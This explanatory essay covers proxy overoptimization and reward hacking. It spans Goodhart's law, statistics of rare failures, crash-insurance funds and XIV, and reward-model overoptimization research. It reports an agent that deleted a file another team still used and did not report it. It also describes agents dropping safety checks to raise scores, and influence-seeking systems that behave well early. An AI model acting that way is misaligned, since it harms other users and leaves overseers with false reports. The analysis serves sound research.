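# Why AI agents that overoptimize a proxy can succeed in testing and fail late or at scale

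## How a bad strategy can pass its tests

An AI agent works through many steps on its own to reach a goal set by a person, such as writing software, answering customers or ordering stock for a shop. Developers train these agents by rewarding results they can score. They test an agent on sample tasks, try it on a small share of real work, and widen its use if the results are good. As an agent gets better at raising its score, it may settle on a strategy that brings small gains on almost every task but causes unmeasured harm that outweighs them. Tests can miss that harm for a long time. Funds that sell crash insurance can similarly earn steady income for years before one very large loss.

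### Proxies and what goes wrong with them

People want an agent to achieve the true objective, but they can seldom measure it directly, so they score the agent on a proxy, a measurable stand-in that captures only part of it. In a school, the true objective might be pupils who can still use their mathematics five years later, and the exam mark is the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy as a compressed version of the objective. Compression discards information, so quite different behaviours end up with the same score. For example, a flawed checker may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument equal marks. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), the instructions a user types to a working agent are also a proxy, because they leave out whatever the user took for granted.

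Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that further gains on it no longer help the true objective, or even harm it. For example, a pupil who practises on past exam papers learns some mathematics from the first few, but by the fiftieth is mostly learning the examiner's habits, in time that could have been spent studying mathematics.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a child promised a treat for a clear floor might push the toys under the bed. Some researchers use the term only for cases where the true objective gets worse. Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched a public tracker of reward hacking in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its task in 0.8% of scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario,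 an agent assigned to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past figures will "tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to control the economy. For example, a call centre's best staff may well have the shortest calls, until a manager pays a bonus for short calls and people start hanging up on difficult customers.

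Several different mechanisms hide behind that one law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks good luck. The top scorer among 500 job applicants is probably good, and probably not quite as good as the score suggests.
- Extremal: optimization moves the proxy into a range where its old link to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, and its highest readings then become a poor guide to damage.
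- Causal: acting on the proxy, or on the strength of it, changes the relationship. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds enough of them, slows the wind.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy. In a story that may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Some of these problems are more worrying than others because a trial is less likely to reveal them. Noise shows up in the first new trial, where the result is somewhat worse than the score suggested. Extremal failures may appear only under strong optimization, and other effects may be too small to notice until a strategy is widely used, just as a single windmill hardly affects the wind. The results of a small trial can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to heavy use.

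### Three routes to a late failure

A latent failure is already built into a system's behaviour but causes no visible harm in testing or early use. This may be because the condition that triggers the harm is rare. For example, an agent that skips the backup before changing a database loses nothing until a change goes wrong. More testing helps, but catching the failure may take more tests than is practical.

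Side effects can also accumulate too slowly for short trials to reveal, however many are run. A landlord who cancels all maintenance looks thrifty for several years. Watching ten times as many buildings for a month each would not expose the problem, because the damage takes longer than that to build up.

In other cases the harm depends on how many people use the strategy. One driver who cuts through a side street saves five minutes. When a navigation app sends ten thousand drivers the same way, the street jams and the saving disappears. A cautious pilot is especially misleading in these cases because the strategy is harmless only while few people use it.

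Medical researchers have long had to judge studies that report no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool clinical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harms, how many patients it followed and for how long. Researchers are more likely to see harms with rare triggers if they follow more patients, and harms that accumulate if they follow them for longer. Neither the number of patients nor the length of the study accounts for harm that comes from wide use of a treatment, such as antibiotic resistance.

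An agent can adopt a bad strategy that passes its tests without intending to deceive anyone. It may drop a safety step simply because its runs scored higher without it, and it may be as unaware of the risk as its developer is. A trial of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly expose a shortcut that fails once in 100 tasks, but 99% of the shortcuts that fail once in 100,000 will pass. A developer who tries many shortcuts and keeps the ones with clean records therefore removes those that fail often and keeps nearly all those that fail rarely.

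### A shortcut that saves $10

As a hypothetical example of the rare-trigger case, suppose a company's payment-processing agent finds a check it can skip. Skipping it saves $10 a task, but once in every 100,000 tasks, on average, the missing check lets through an error that costs $2 million. These errors cost an average of $20 a task, so the shortcut has a net cost of $10 a task.

The company sees the savings at once. If each task independently carries the same 1 in 100,000 risk of failure, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. A trial of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of no failures, in which case the team can report $10,000 saved and no incidents. The company then runs a pilot of 20,000 tasks, which has an 82% chance of saving $200,000 without a failure. At full use, with 1,000 tasks a day, the chance that a failure has occurred passes 50% after about ten weeks, and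 the chance of a whole year without one is only about 2.6%. Over that year the company should expect to save $3.65 million and lose $7.3 million.

The clean pilot is only weak evidence against the flaw. Suppose a manager thought beforehand that the shortcut was equally likely to be harmless or to have exactly this flaw. After 20,000 clean tasks, she should lower her estimate of the flaw from 50% to 45%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows that, in general, when an AI model is tested for a fixed number of trials, a clean result is weaker evidence against rarer harms.

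### How many clean trials would be enough

If n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this rule of thumb the rule of three.

To derive it, let p be the unknown failure rate. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

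(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

The shortcut breaks even at one failure in 200,000 tasks, where failures cost an average of $10 per task, the same amount it saves. The upper limit, 3/n, falls to that rate when n is 600,000. At 1,000 tasks a day, the company would need about twenty months without a single failure just to show that the shortcut probably does not lose money.

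| Clean tasks | Savings on the books | Chance that this shortcut gets so far | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 99% | 1 in 333 |
| 20,000 | $200,000 | 82% | 1 in 6,667 |
| 365,000 | $3.65 million | 2.6% | 1 in 121,667 |
| 600,000 | $6 million | 0.25% | 1 in 200,000 |

A company would probably act on the second row. A failure rate of 1 in 6,667 would cost $300 a task. The pilot could therefore have succeeded whether the shortcut earns $10 a task or loses $290.

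Doctors have used this arithmetic for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. An older example involves the dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The standard dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new dye described 167 patients with no such reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new dye's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the standard dye.

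Evaluators of AI now make the same calculation. By Kaur's figures, 299 test prompts without a harmful answer can rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a planned test of how reliably agents operate computer networks, estimates that it will need a few hundred damage-free runs for each condition to support a claim of that size. An ordinary test budget can cover a few hundred runs, but few developers could run 600,000 realistic trials of a single shortcut before release.

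Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, raise a fair objection to relying heavily on the rule. Its upper limit is not a best estimate, and people usually know something before the first trial. Starting from the old dye's record, they put the new dye's risk after 167 clean patients at about 0.02%, far below the rule's limit of 1.8%. The payments company could reason the same way, and would need far fewer clean trials, if it had, say, twenty years of records from clerks who skipped the same check. But a shortcut that an agent has just found may have no such history. If the agent found it by moving outside ordinary practice, records of ordinary practice are weak evidence about its risk, which is the extremal problem again.

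The rule can also underestimate the chance that a pilot misses the error, because it treats the trials as independent and real failures often cluster. Suppose the costly error can occur only on one day in a hundred, when an outside system is down. A pilot that runs all its 20,000 tasks in a single day then has a 99% chance of showing no error, instead of 82%, because it is in effect one trial.

The company also has to know which failure it is counting. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for failures that nobody has listed. It puts an upper limit on the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure not yet seen, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop testing. The method improves testing for rare triggers, but it still relies on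 test tasks that resemble real use or differ from it in known ways. It also evaluates each run separately, so it does not cover damage that builds up over years or appears only with a million users.

### The same worry for a whole society

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, was an early description of this problem at the largest scale. Christiano argued that machine learning makes it much easier to reach goals that people can measure over short periods, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals behind them, such as less crime. In his account, people notice the gaps and fix the proxies for a while. They also do get richer for a time, so they can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. As the systems grow more complex, people hand the repairs over to machines that pursue measurable goals.

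The essay's second half adds systems that seek influence and behave well early on because good behaviour helps them gain it. It ends in what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack pushes a few automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for, their failures add to the shock, and more systems fail. Unlike the first half, where the drift needs only proxies and strong optimization, this half involves something like strategy by the machines.

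Carl Shulman doubted in a comment that the slow stage could last. He wrote that if people had fairly well-aligned AI systems, they would use them to build better ones and largely undo the damage. To do that, they would have to notice the damage while they could still act. The payments company can drop its shortcut the day after its first $2 million error. But if thousands of companies depended on the same shortcut and one event triggered all the errors together, dropping it afterward would be too late to prevent most of the loss.

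## A fund that earns steady profits by selling crash insurance

Many investors deliberately make the same kind of trade as the payments company by selling put options, which insure the buyer against a crash. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike price, for a limited time. For example, someone who owns a share worth $100 might pay $1 for the right to sell it for $93 during the next three months. If the price stays above $93, the buyer has no use for that right and the seller keeps the $1. If the price falls to $60, the seller must pay $93 for a share worth $60, and loses $32 after counting the $1.

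In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (2001), the MIT economist Andrew Lo described a hypothetical hedge fund that only sold such insurance. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools, mostly for institutions and wealthy people.) He named it Capital Decimation Partners and calculated what it would have earned at real market prices from 1992 to 1999, starting with $10 million. The fund regularly sold puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with strike prices about 7% below the index. The puts expired within three months.

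The fund made its first trade in December 1991, when the index stood at 387. It sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike price of 360. Each contract covered 100 units of the index, so at $4.625 a unit the fund took in about $1.06 million. When the puts expired in March, the index was at 411 and the fund owed nothing. If the index had instead fallen by 20%, as it did on a single day in October 1987, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million, more than its starting capital and the income from the sale combined.

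No such fall came during the eight years, and the results were superb:

| 1992–1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The fund's two worst months, August and September 1998, followed Russia's default on its government debt. It lost 18.3% and then 16.2%, but gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87%. The index's largest monthly fall in the whole period was only 8.9%, so the record was little evidence of how much the fund would lose in a 20% fall. A client could easily have concluded from the recovery that the fund had survived its crisis.

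### Why the Sharpe ratio misses the risk

High returns alone do not make a good fund, because a manager can get them by taking big risks. Investors therefore often compare funds by the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe devised in 1966:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free return is what a safe government bond pays. The standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around their average. A fund that beats the safe bond by 10 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a ratio of 1.

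The Sharpe ratio is a flawed proxy because investors calculate its standard deviation from past returns. Suppose a fund beats the safe bond by either 1% or 2% a month, with equal chances, except that in one month out of 100, on average, it loses everything. The fund has a 55% chance of getting through five years without a total loss, and if it does, its yearly Sharpe ratio for that period will be about 10. If the calculation includes total losses at their true frequency, the ratio is about 0.17.

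Lo points out that the standard deviation of a put-selling strategy tends to look low for this reason. Institutions that allocate money among funds by measured risk can then give such a fund an unusually large share.

*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the strategy that gives a manager with no skill the highest possible ratio. The manager sells puts together with call options, which give the buyer the right to buy at a fixed price. Selling calls gives away the fund's best months, which raises the ratio because unusually good months add to the scatter. Selling puts brings in a little extra in ordinary months in exchange for a rare disaster. The paper describes the result as regular modest profits with occasional crashes. It also considers a hypothetical analyst who always knows which companies will beat the others in their industry. Her returns are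 positive every year, but her ratio is only 4.26 because some years are so much better than others.

An investor who searches hard enough for high Sharpe ratios tends to find sellers of crash insurance, whether or not anyone meant to sell it. Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund whose manager boasted in 1998 of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio, seems to have been one. Goetzmann and colleagues, citing a newspaper account, report that he promised 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and said the fund could lose money only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30%. One of the fund's investors, the Art Institute of Chicago, lost nearly $43 million.

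### 475 years of data

An investor might try to skip the ratio and estimate the chance of a disaster directly. Lo calculated how long that would take. Let p be the chance of a crash in any one year, and suppose the investor estimates it by the share of past years that had one. After T years, the standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p)/T)

If the true p is 5% and the investor wants a standard error of 1 percentage point, then T = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years. Even then, the investor could say with 95% confidence only that the risk is within about two percentage points of the estimate, for example between 3% and 7%.

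The rule of three requires less data than an estimate does, because it only sets an upper limit on a risk after a record with no disasters. But judging whether $1 is a fair price for insurance requires an estimate. Analysts can produce one much faster if they assume that returns follow a bell curve and extrapolate from ordinary months, but this understates the chance of a disaster because hedge fund returns are heavy-tailed. Collecting 475 years of data wouldn't give a reliable estimate either, because no market keeps the same risks for that long.

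### How to copy a skilled manager without any skill

A fund manager can exploit this shortage of data. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, describe a man named Oz who opens a hedge fund with $100 million. He promises to beat one-year government bonds, which pay 4%, by at least 10 percentage points a year. He charges the customary fees, 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the benchmark. He has no idea how to pick investments, so he does this:

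1. He chooses an event that has a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500. He then sells binary calls on it, which are contracts that pay $1 million each if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A fair price for one is $100,000.
2. He puts the clients' $100 million and the money from the calls into government bonds, so that he can pay if he has to. With c calls he needs c million dollars, and he has 100 + 0.1c. Setting the two equal gives c ≈ 111.
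3. At the end of the year there is a 90% chance that he owes nothing. The fund then holds about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. In the other 10% of cases he pays out $111 million, and his clients are left with about $4.5 million in interest.

In a good year, Oz collects fees of about 4.3% and his clients still gain 11.2%. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, after which the fund can close with a perfect record. His expected fees over the five years are more than $19 million, even allowing for crashes. Before fees, the average value of the fund after one year is about $104 million, the same as if the clients had bought the bonds themselves.

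Foster and Young then prove that Oz could copy almost anyone. Take a skilled manager whose returns are x₁ times the benchmark in the first year, x₂ times in the second, and so on for T years, with no multiple below 1. A manager without skill can produce exactly the same series with probability

1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

whatever the benchmark itself does. The proof generalizes Oz's trick. To reach a multiple x in one year, the manager picks an event with probability 1 − 1/x and sells calls on it at their fair price. If he sells as many as he can cover, he has x times the original fund to put into the benchmark. With probability 1/x the event does not happen and he keeps it all, so he has earned x times the benchmark return. Otherwise he loses everything. The average result is (1/x) × x = 1, exactly the benchmark, so he has added nothing. The next year he does it again, and the yearly probabilities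 multiply.

| Yearly return above the benchmark | Chance of faking it for 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Modest claims are therefore the hardest to check. A manager who beats the market by 3% a year for ten years looks excellent, but an impostor has a 74% chance of doing the same. More frequent reports don't help. With daily reports, each day's gain is tiny and easier to fake, and the chances still multiply to 74% over ten years.

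Investors also see a filtered sample, since most hedge fund databases drop funds that have closed. Lo calculates that among 30 funds with no skill, the top performer would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of about 2 through luck alone, which is slightly higher than Capital Decimation Partners' ratio.

Foster and Young observe that a manager who wrongly believes in his own talent has the same reasons as a con artist to take these gambles, and his clients lose just as much.

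### Paying managers later does not solve it

Holding back the manager's pay until the results are in doesn't remove his incentive to fake returns. Foster and Young worked through a case in which the manager receives nothing for ten years and then gets 20% of whatever he has earned above the benchmark, which doubles in that time. If he fakes an extra 3% a year on a $100 million fund, he still has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million, and setting up the scheme costs him almost nothing. Making him invest his own money in the fund does little better, partly because he can quietly place bets elsewhere that cancel his share of the losses.

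Fines deter skilled managers as well as impostors. A fine is enforceable only if the manager locks up a deposit d at the start. Let X be the product of the yearly multiples and F the fee for achieving them. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit herself and earned d(X − 1) on it, so she will take the job only if F is more than d(X − 1). An impostor earns F with probability 1/X and loses the deposit with probability 1 − 1/X. If he cares only about average gains, he will take the job if F/X is more than d(1 − 1/X). Multiplying both sides by X gives the same condition as the skilled manager's, so any fine that keeps out such impostors also keeps out skilled managers.

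In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) extended the argument to postponed bonuses and clawbacks, two reforms then under discussion. Clawbacks force managers to return past bonuses after a loss, so at worst a manager ends up roughly where he started. Foster and Young concluded that neither reform would end the gaming unless managers also had to reveal their positions and strategies, because no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate the skilled from the unskilled. Pay schemes are harder to protect than measurements, since Foster and Young note that some measures of performance do resist manipulation.

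Some evidence suggests that real managers collect fees on gains their clients later lose. Bendavid, Birru and Rossi found in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* that over 22 years hedge funds took about 50% of their investors' combined profits in incentive fees, though the average contract set the rate at about 20%. Managers shared in the gains but not the losses, clients moved money into funds that had just done well, and funds that had lost money often closed before making it back. The finding covers losses of every kind, so it does not show how many of these funds were selling crash insurance.

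Investors may miss a fund's crash risk even when they can see all its positions. Anyone who saw the contracts of Capital Decimation Partners would know at once what it was doing, so Lo invented a second fund that owned only shares and cash. Its weekly reports listed 500 stocks. When the price of one fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013, and it sold shares as the price recovered. The trades followed a formula that reproduces the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put on ten million shares with a strike price of $25, though they looked like ordinary buying low and selling high. If the price kept falling, the fund would keep buying, and would hold the most shares just when they were losing the most value. To see this danger, an investor had to work out the rule behind the trades and consider what the fund would do at prices that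 had not yet occurred.

### The collapse of XIV

XIV was a real product that went through this whole cycle. The bank Credit Suisse issued it from 2010 as a note that anyone could buy on a stock exchange. Its value depended on futures on the VIX, an index of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next 30 days. Futures are contracts to settle at a later date at a price agreed now. XIV moved in the opposite direction to these futures each day, so when they fell by 1%, it gained 1%. Its owners made money while markets were calm, which they were for most of eight years.

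On February 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell by about 4%, which was a bad day for the stock market but hardly a historic one. The VIX, however, had its largest one-day rise since the crash of 1987, and XIV lost nearly all its value. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, explained how this happened in *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018).

A product like XIV is designed to deliver the opposite of each day's move in VIX futures, so its issuer keeps a bet against the futures equal in size to the product's assets. Suppose the product has $100 in assets and a $100 bet against the futures, which then rise by 30%. It loses $30, leaving $70 in assets, but the bet has grown to $130. The issuer has to buy $60 of futures before the end of the day to bring the bet down to $70. If the purchase pushes the price up, the product loses more and the issuer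 has to buy again.

A small product could do this without moving the price, but by 2018 XIV and related products were large compared with the market they traded in. Some of these products promised twice the daily rise in VIX futures, so their issuers also had to buy after a rise, to enlarge their bets. Other traders knew this and began bidding up the price at about 3:30 p.m. The BIS reports that 115,862 contracts, about a quarter of the entire market, changed hands within one minute at 4:08. The CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, a summary of research by Patrick Augustin and two colleagues, attributes the collapse to this forced buying in a market where a few products held a large share.

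Investors who sued Credit Suisse said that a 4% fall in the S&P 500 would normally have raised VIX futures by 15% to 25%, but that the futures rose by nearly 100% that day (*Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG*, Second Circuit, 2021). On those figures, XIV would have lost at most a quarter of its value if it had been too small to affect the price. Instead it fell by 84% according to the BIS, or by 96% on the calculated value that the investors use. XIV's early success was a poor guide to its later risk because it attracted the money that made XIV large enough to affect the price.

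Recent buyers bore much of the loss. In the week before the crash, the bank issued at least 4.2 million new notes, increasing the number outstanding by more than 38.9%. It had sold some notes for as much as $135 each but later redeemed them all for $5.99 each, and investors lost about $1.8 billion. They accuse the bank of deliberately making the crash worse to profit from it. The Second Circuit, a US appeals court, allowed that claim to proceed without deciding whether it was true. The case was still open in March 2026, when Cohen Milstein, a law firm representing the investors, filed the *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). According to the complaint, Credit Suisse announced that its own hedging had spared it any loss on the day of the crash.

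### When selling crash insurance is reasonable

Lo does not object to selling crash insurance. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, cover rare, very large losses from events such as hurricanes, and society is better off because they do. But they study how often each kind of catastrophe happens and how much it costs, and they keep enough capital to pay. Buyers of crash insurance also often pay more than the average payout because they dislike the risk, so a seller who can survive the bad years may earn a profit over the long run. Capital Decimation Partners might even have been a good investment for someone who knew what it was and put in only a little, but investors could not tell from its record whether it was.

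By this standard, the seller should disclose the risk, charge enough for it and hold reserves against it. Oz conceals what he is selling. XIV is a harder case, because its prospectus warned buyers that "the long term expected value of your ETNs is zero" and described the notes as a tool for daily trading. Many people held them for much longer. The prospectus also stated that the bank had no reason to believe its own trading would materially affect the index, which is one of the statements the investors dispute. Most buyers probably had no reserve for losing nearly everything in one afternoon.

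If the payments company had kept a reserve of $20 a task for future errors, its books would have shown a loss of $10 a task from the first day, and it would have decided differently. But it would have needed to know the failure rate to set that reserve, which makes the comparison with finance less apt. A put option has a market price and a contract that specifies when the seller must pay and how much. An AI agent's shortcut has neither, so an insurer asked to cover it would have to start by guessing the risk.

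### Four conditions to check

The danger is greatest when four conditions hold together, and the cases in the following sections meet them to different degrees:

- The gain is steady, and someone measures it.
- The loss is rare or late, and nobody measures it in the meantime.
- Whoever chooses the strategy collects the reward before the loss arrives. For a fund manager the reward is a yearly fee, and for an AI agent in training it may be a score at the end of each task.
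- Other people bear much of the loss.

The payments company meets the first two conditions. It would meet the third if the team behind the agent received its bonus at the end of the pilot, and the fourth if customers bore most of the loss from each $2 million error.

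## Reward models: gains that peak and then reverse

During training, a program can score an AI agent's solution to an equation by checking the answer, but it can't check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For tasks like writing the letter, developers often train a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They train it on which answer people chose in thousands of pairs, and it can then score millions of new answers without those people. Its score is a proxy, as are passed tests and user ratings, which developers also use as rewards.

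Developers optimize against a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization, but the language model stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the language model over many steps so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers.

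### A large model in place of human judges

With either method, answers can improve for a while and then get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each of these proxies.

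The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, with almost four times the sponge's proxy score and a much lower gold score. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, and the decline is clear only in averages over many questions.

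To compare amounts of optimization, Gao and his co-authors used the KL divergence, which measures how far a changed model's behaviour has moved from the original's. For each answer the changed model gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and then averages these logarithms over all its answers. Two models that behave identically have a KL divergence of 0. For best-of-n sampling it is

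KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes the overoptimization that eventually cancels it. The researchers chose the first formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The second formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

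As the proxy reward models got larger, β shrank smoothly in both formulas. α also changed smoothly in best-of-n sampling but stayed almost constant in reinforcement learning. A larger reward model therefore allows more reinforcement learning before the peak. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

### Sixteen answers and a million

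Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented numbers). The best-of-n formula becomes R = d − 0.2d². Its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5, so true quality peaks there with a gain of 1.25. This happens at n of about 1,400. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero. Suppose also that the proxy score rises by exactly d, which simplifies Gao and colleagues' finding that it grew roughly linearly with d.

| Answers to choose from | Gain in proxy score (d) | Gain in true quality |
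|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

A team that tries 1, 4 and 16 answers per question sees only improvement. Human judges would confirm this, because the answers really are better. Adding more test questions would not reveal the later decline, because the trial uses too little optimization to reach the peak. If the team then moves to a million answers per question, it generates 62,500 times as much text and gets about the same quality as with 16.

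Best-of-n sampling approaches the decline slowly, and generating 200 billion answers to one question is impractical. Reinforcement learning can go further. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The second formula peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where ln d = α/β, when d is e (about 2.7) times as large. If quality peaked after 1,000 steps, a run of about 2,700 steps would wipe out the gain.

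Unlike the losses from selling crash insurance, this decline doesn't depend on a rare event. The average answer gets worse, so anyone who compared answers from before and after the peak could discover it, but a developer who watches only the proxy score will miss it.

### Why quality falls

Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error follow bell curves of equal width. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so average quality keeps rising. Gao and his co-authors attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to favour length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data.

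*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the size of the proxy's rarest errors also matters. The paper writes the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. Formally, the chance of an error above t must shrink more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

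Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to the original, hoping that this will stop it from going far wrong. Kwa and his co-authors proved that this can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. For any proxy score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy (a way of behaving) reaches that average score within that limit but has almost no more true value than the original.

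To see how, suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above t is 1/t², for any t of at least 1. The average score is then 2. One answer in a million scores above 1,000, and those answers average 2,000. Now change the model so that it gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The average score rises by about 20, and the KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08

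That is less than half the KL divergence of picking the better of two answers. If the model instead gave an answer scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average would again rise by 20, but the KL divergence would be only 0.00015. If those scores come from errors, users gain nothing.

A trial of 1,000 answers would then have a 99% chance of containing none of the strange ones, as with the payments company's shortcut. Unlike the shortcut, this policy gets its extra score from rare answers that score extremely high. The theorem shows only that these answers can be worthless, and does not establish whether they do harm.

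Light-tailed errors, whose extremes are rarer, are harmless if they are also independent of true value. The best policy's true value then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided true value has no ceiling. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proved that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on the tail of the error distribution.

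Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked light-tailed, and the scores of random strings were light-tailed for one model and ambiguous for the other. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. If a chatbot gave the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its answers, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13, slightly more than that of picking the best of a million answers. The search covered only a tiny part of possible texts, so it could have missed some with more extreme scores.

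If errors are light-tailed, the decline that OpenAI measured needs another explanation. Kwa and his co-authors think the errors depend on true value, perhaps because the features that produce very high errors also make an answer bad. In their example, a reward model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, but the highest scores still go to overrated middling answers, so strong enough optimization brings true value back to where it started. Kwa and his co-authors also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

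When a proxy's error depends on true quality, optimization can push true value below its starting point. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case with heavy-tailed errors in which true value falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the tail is lighter. When quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, true value keeps rising even if the two are correlated. Measuring the tail of a reward model's scores is therefore useful, but it cannot show on its own that more optimization is safe.

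Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve, with averages μ_right and μ_wrong and standard deviations σ_right and σ_wrong. With few answers the group with the higher average usually wins, and with many the group with the wider spread does. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy rises and then falls towards zero. The turning point is roughly

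n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

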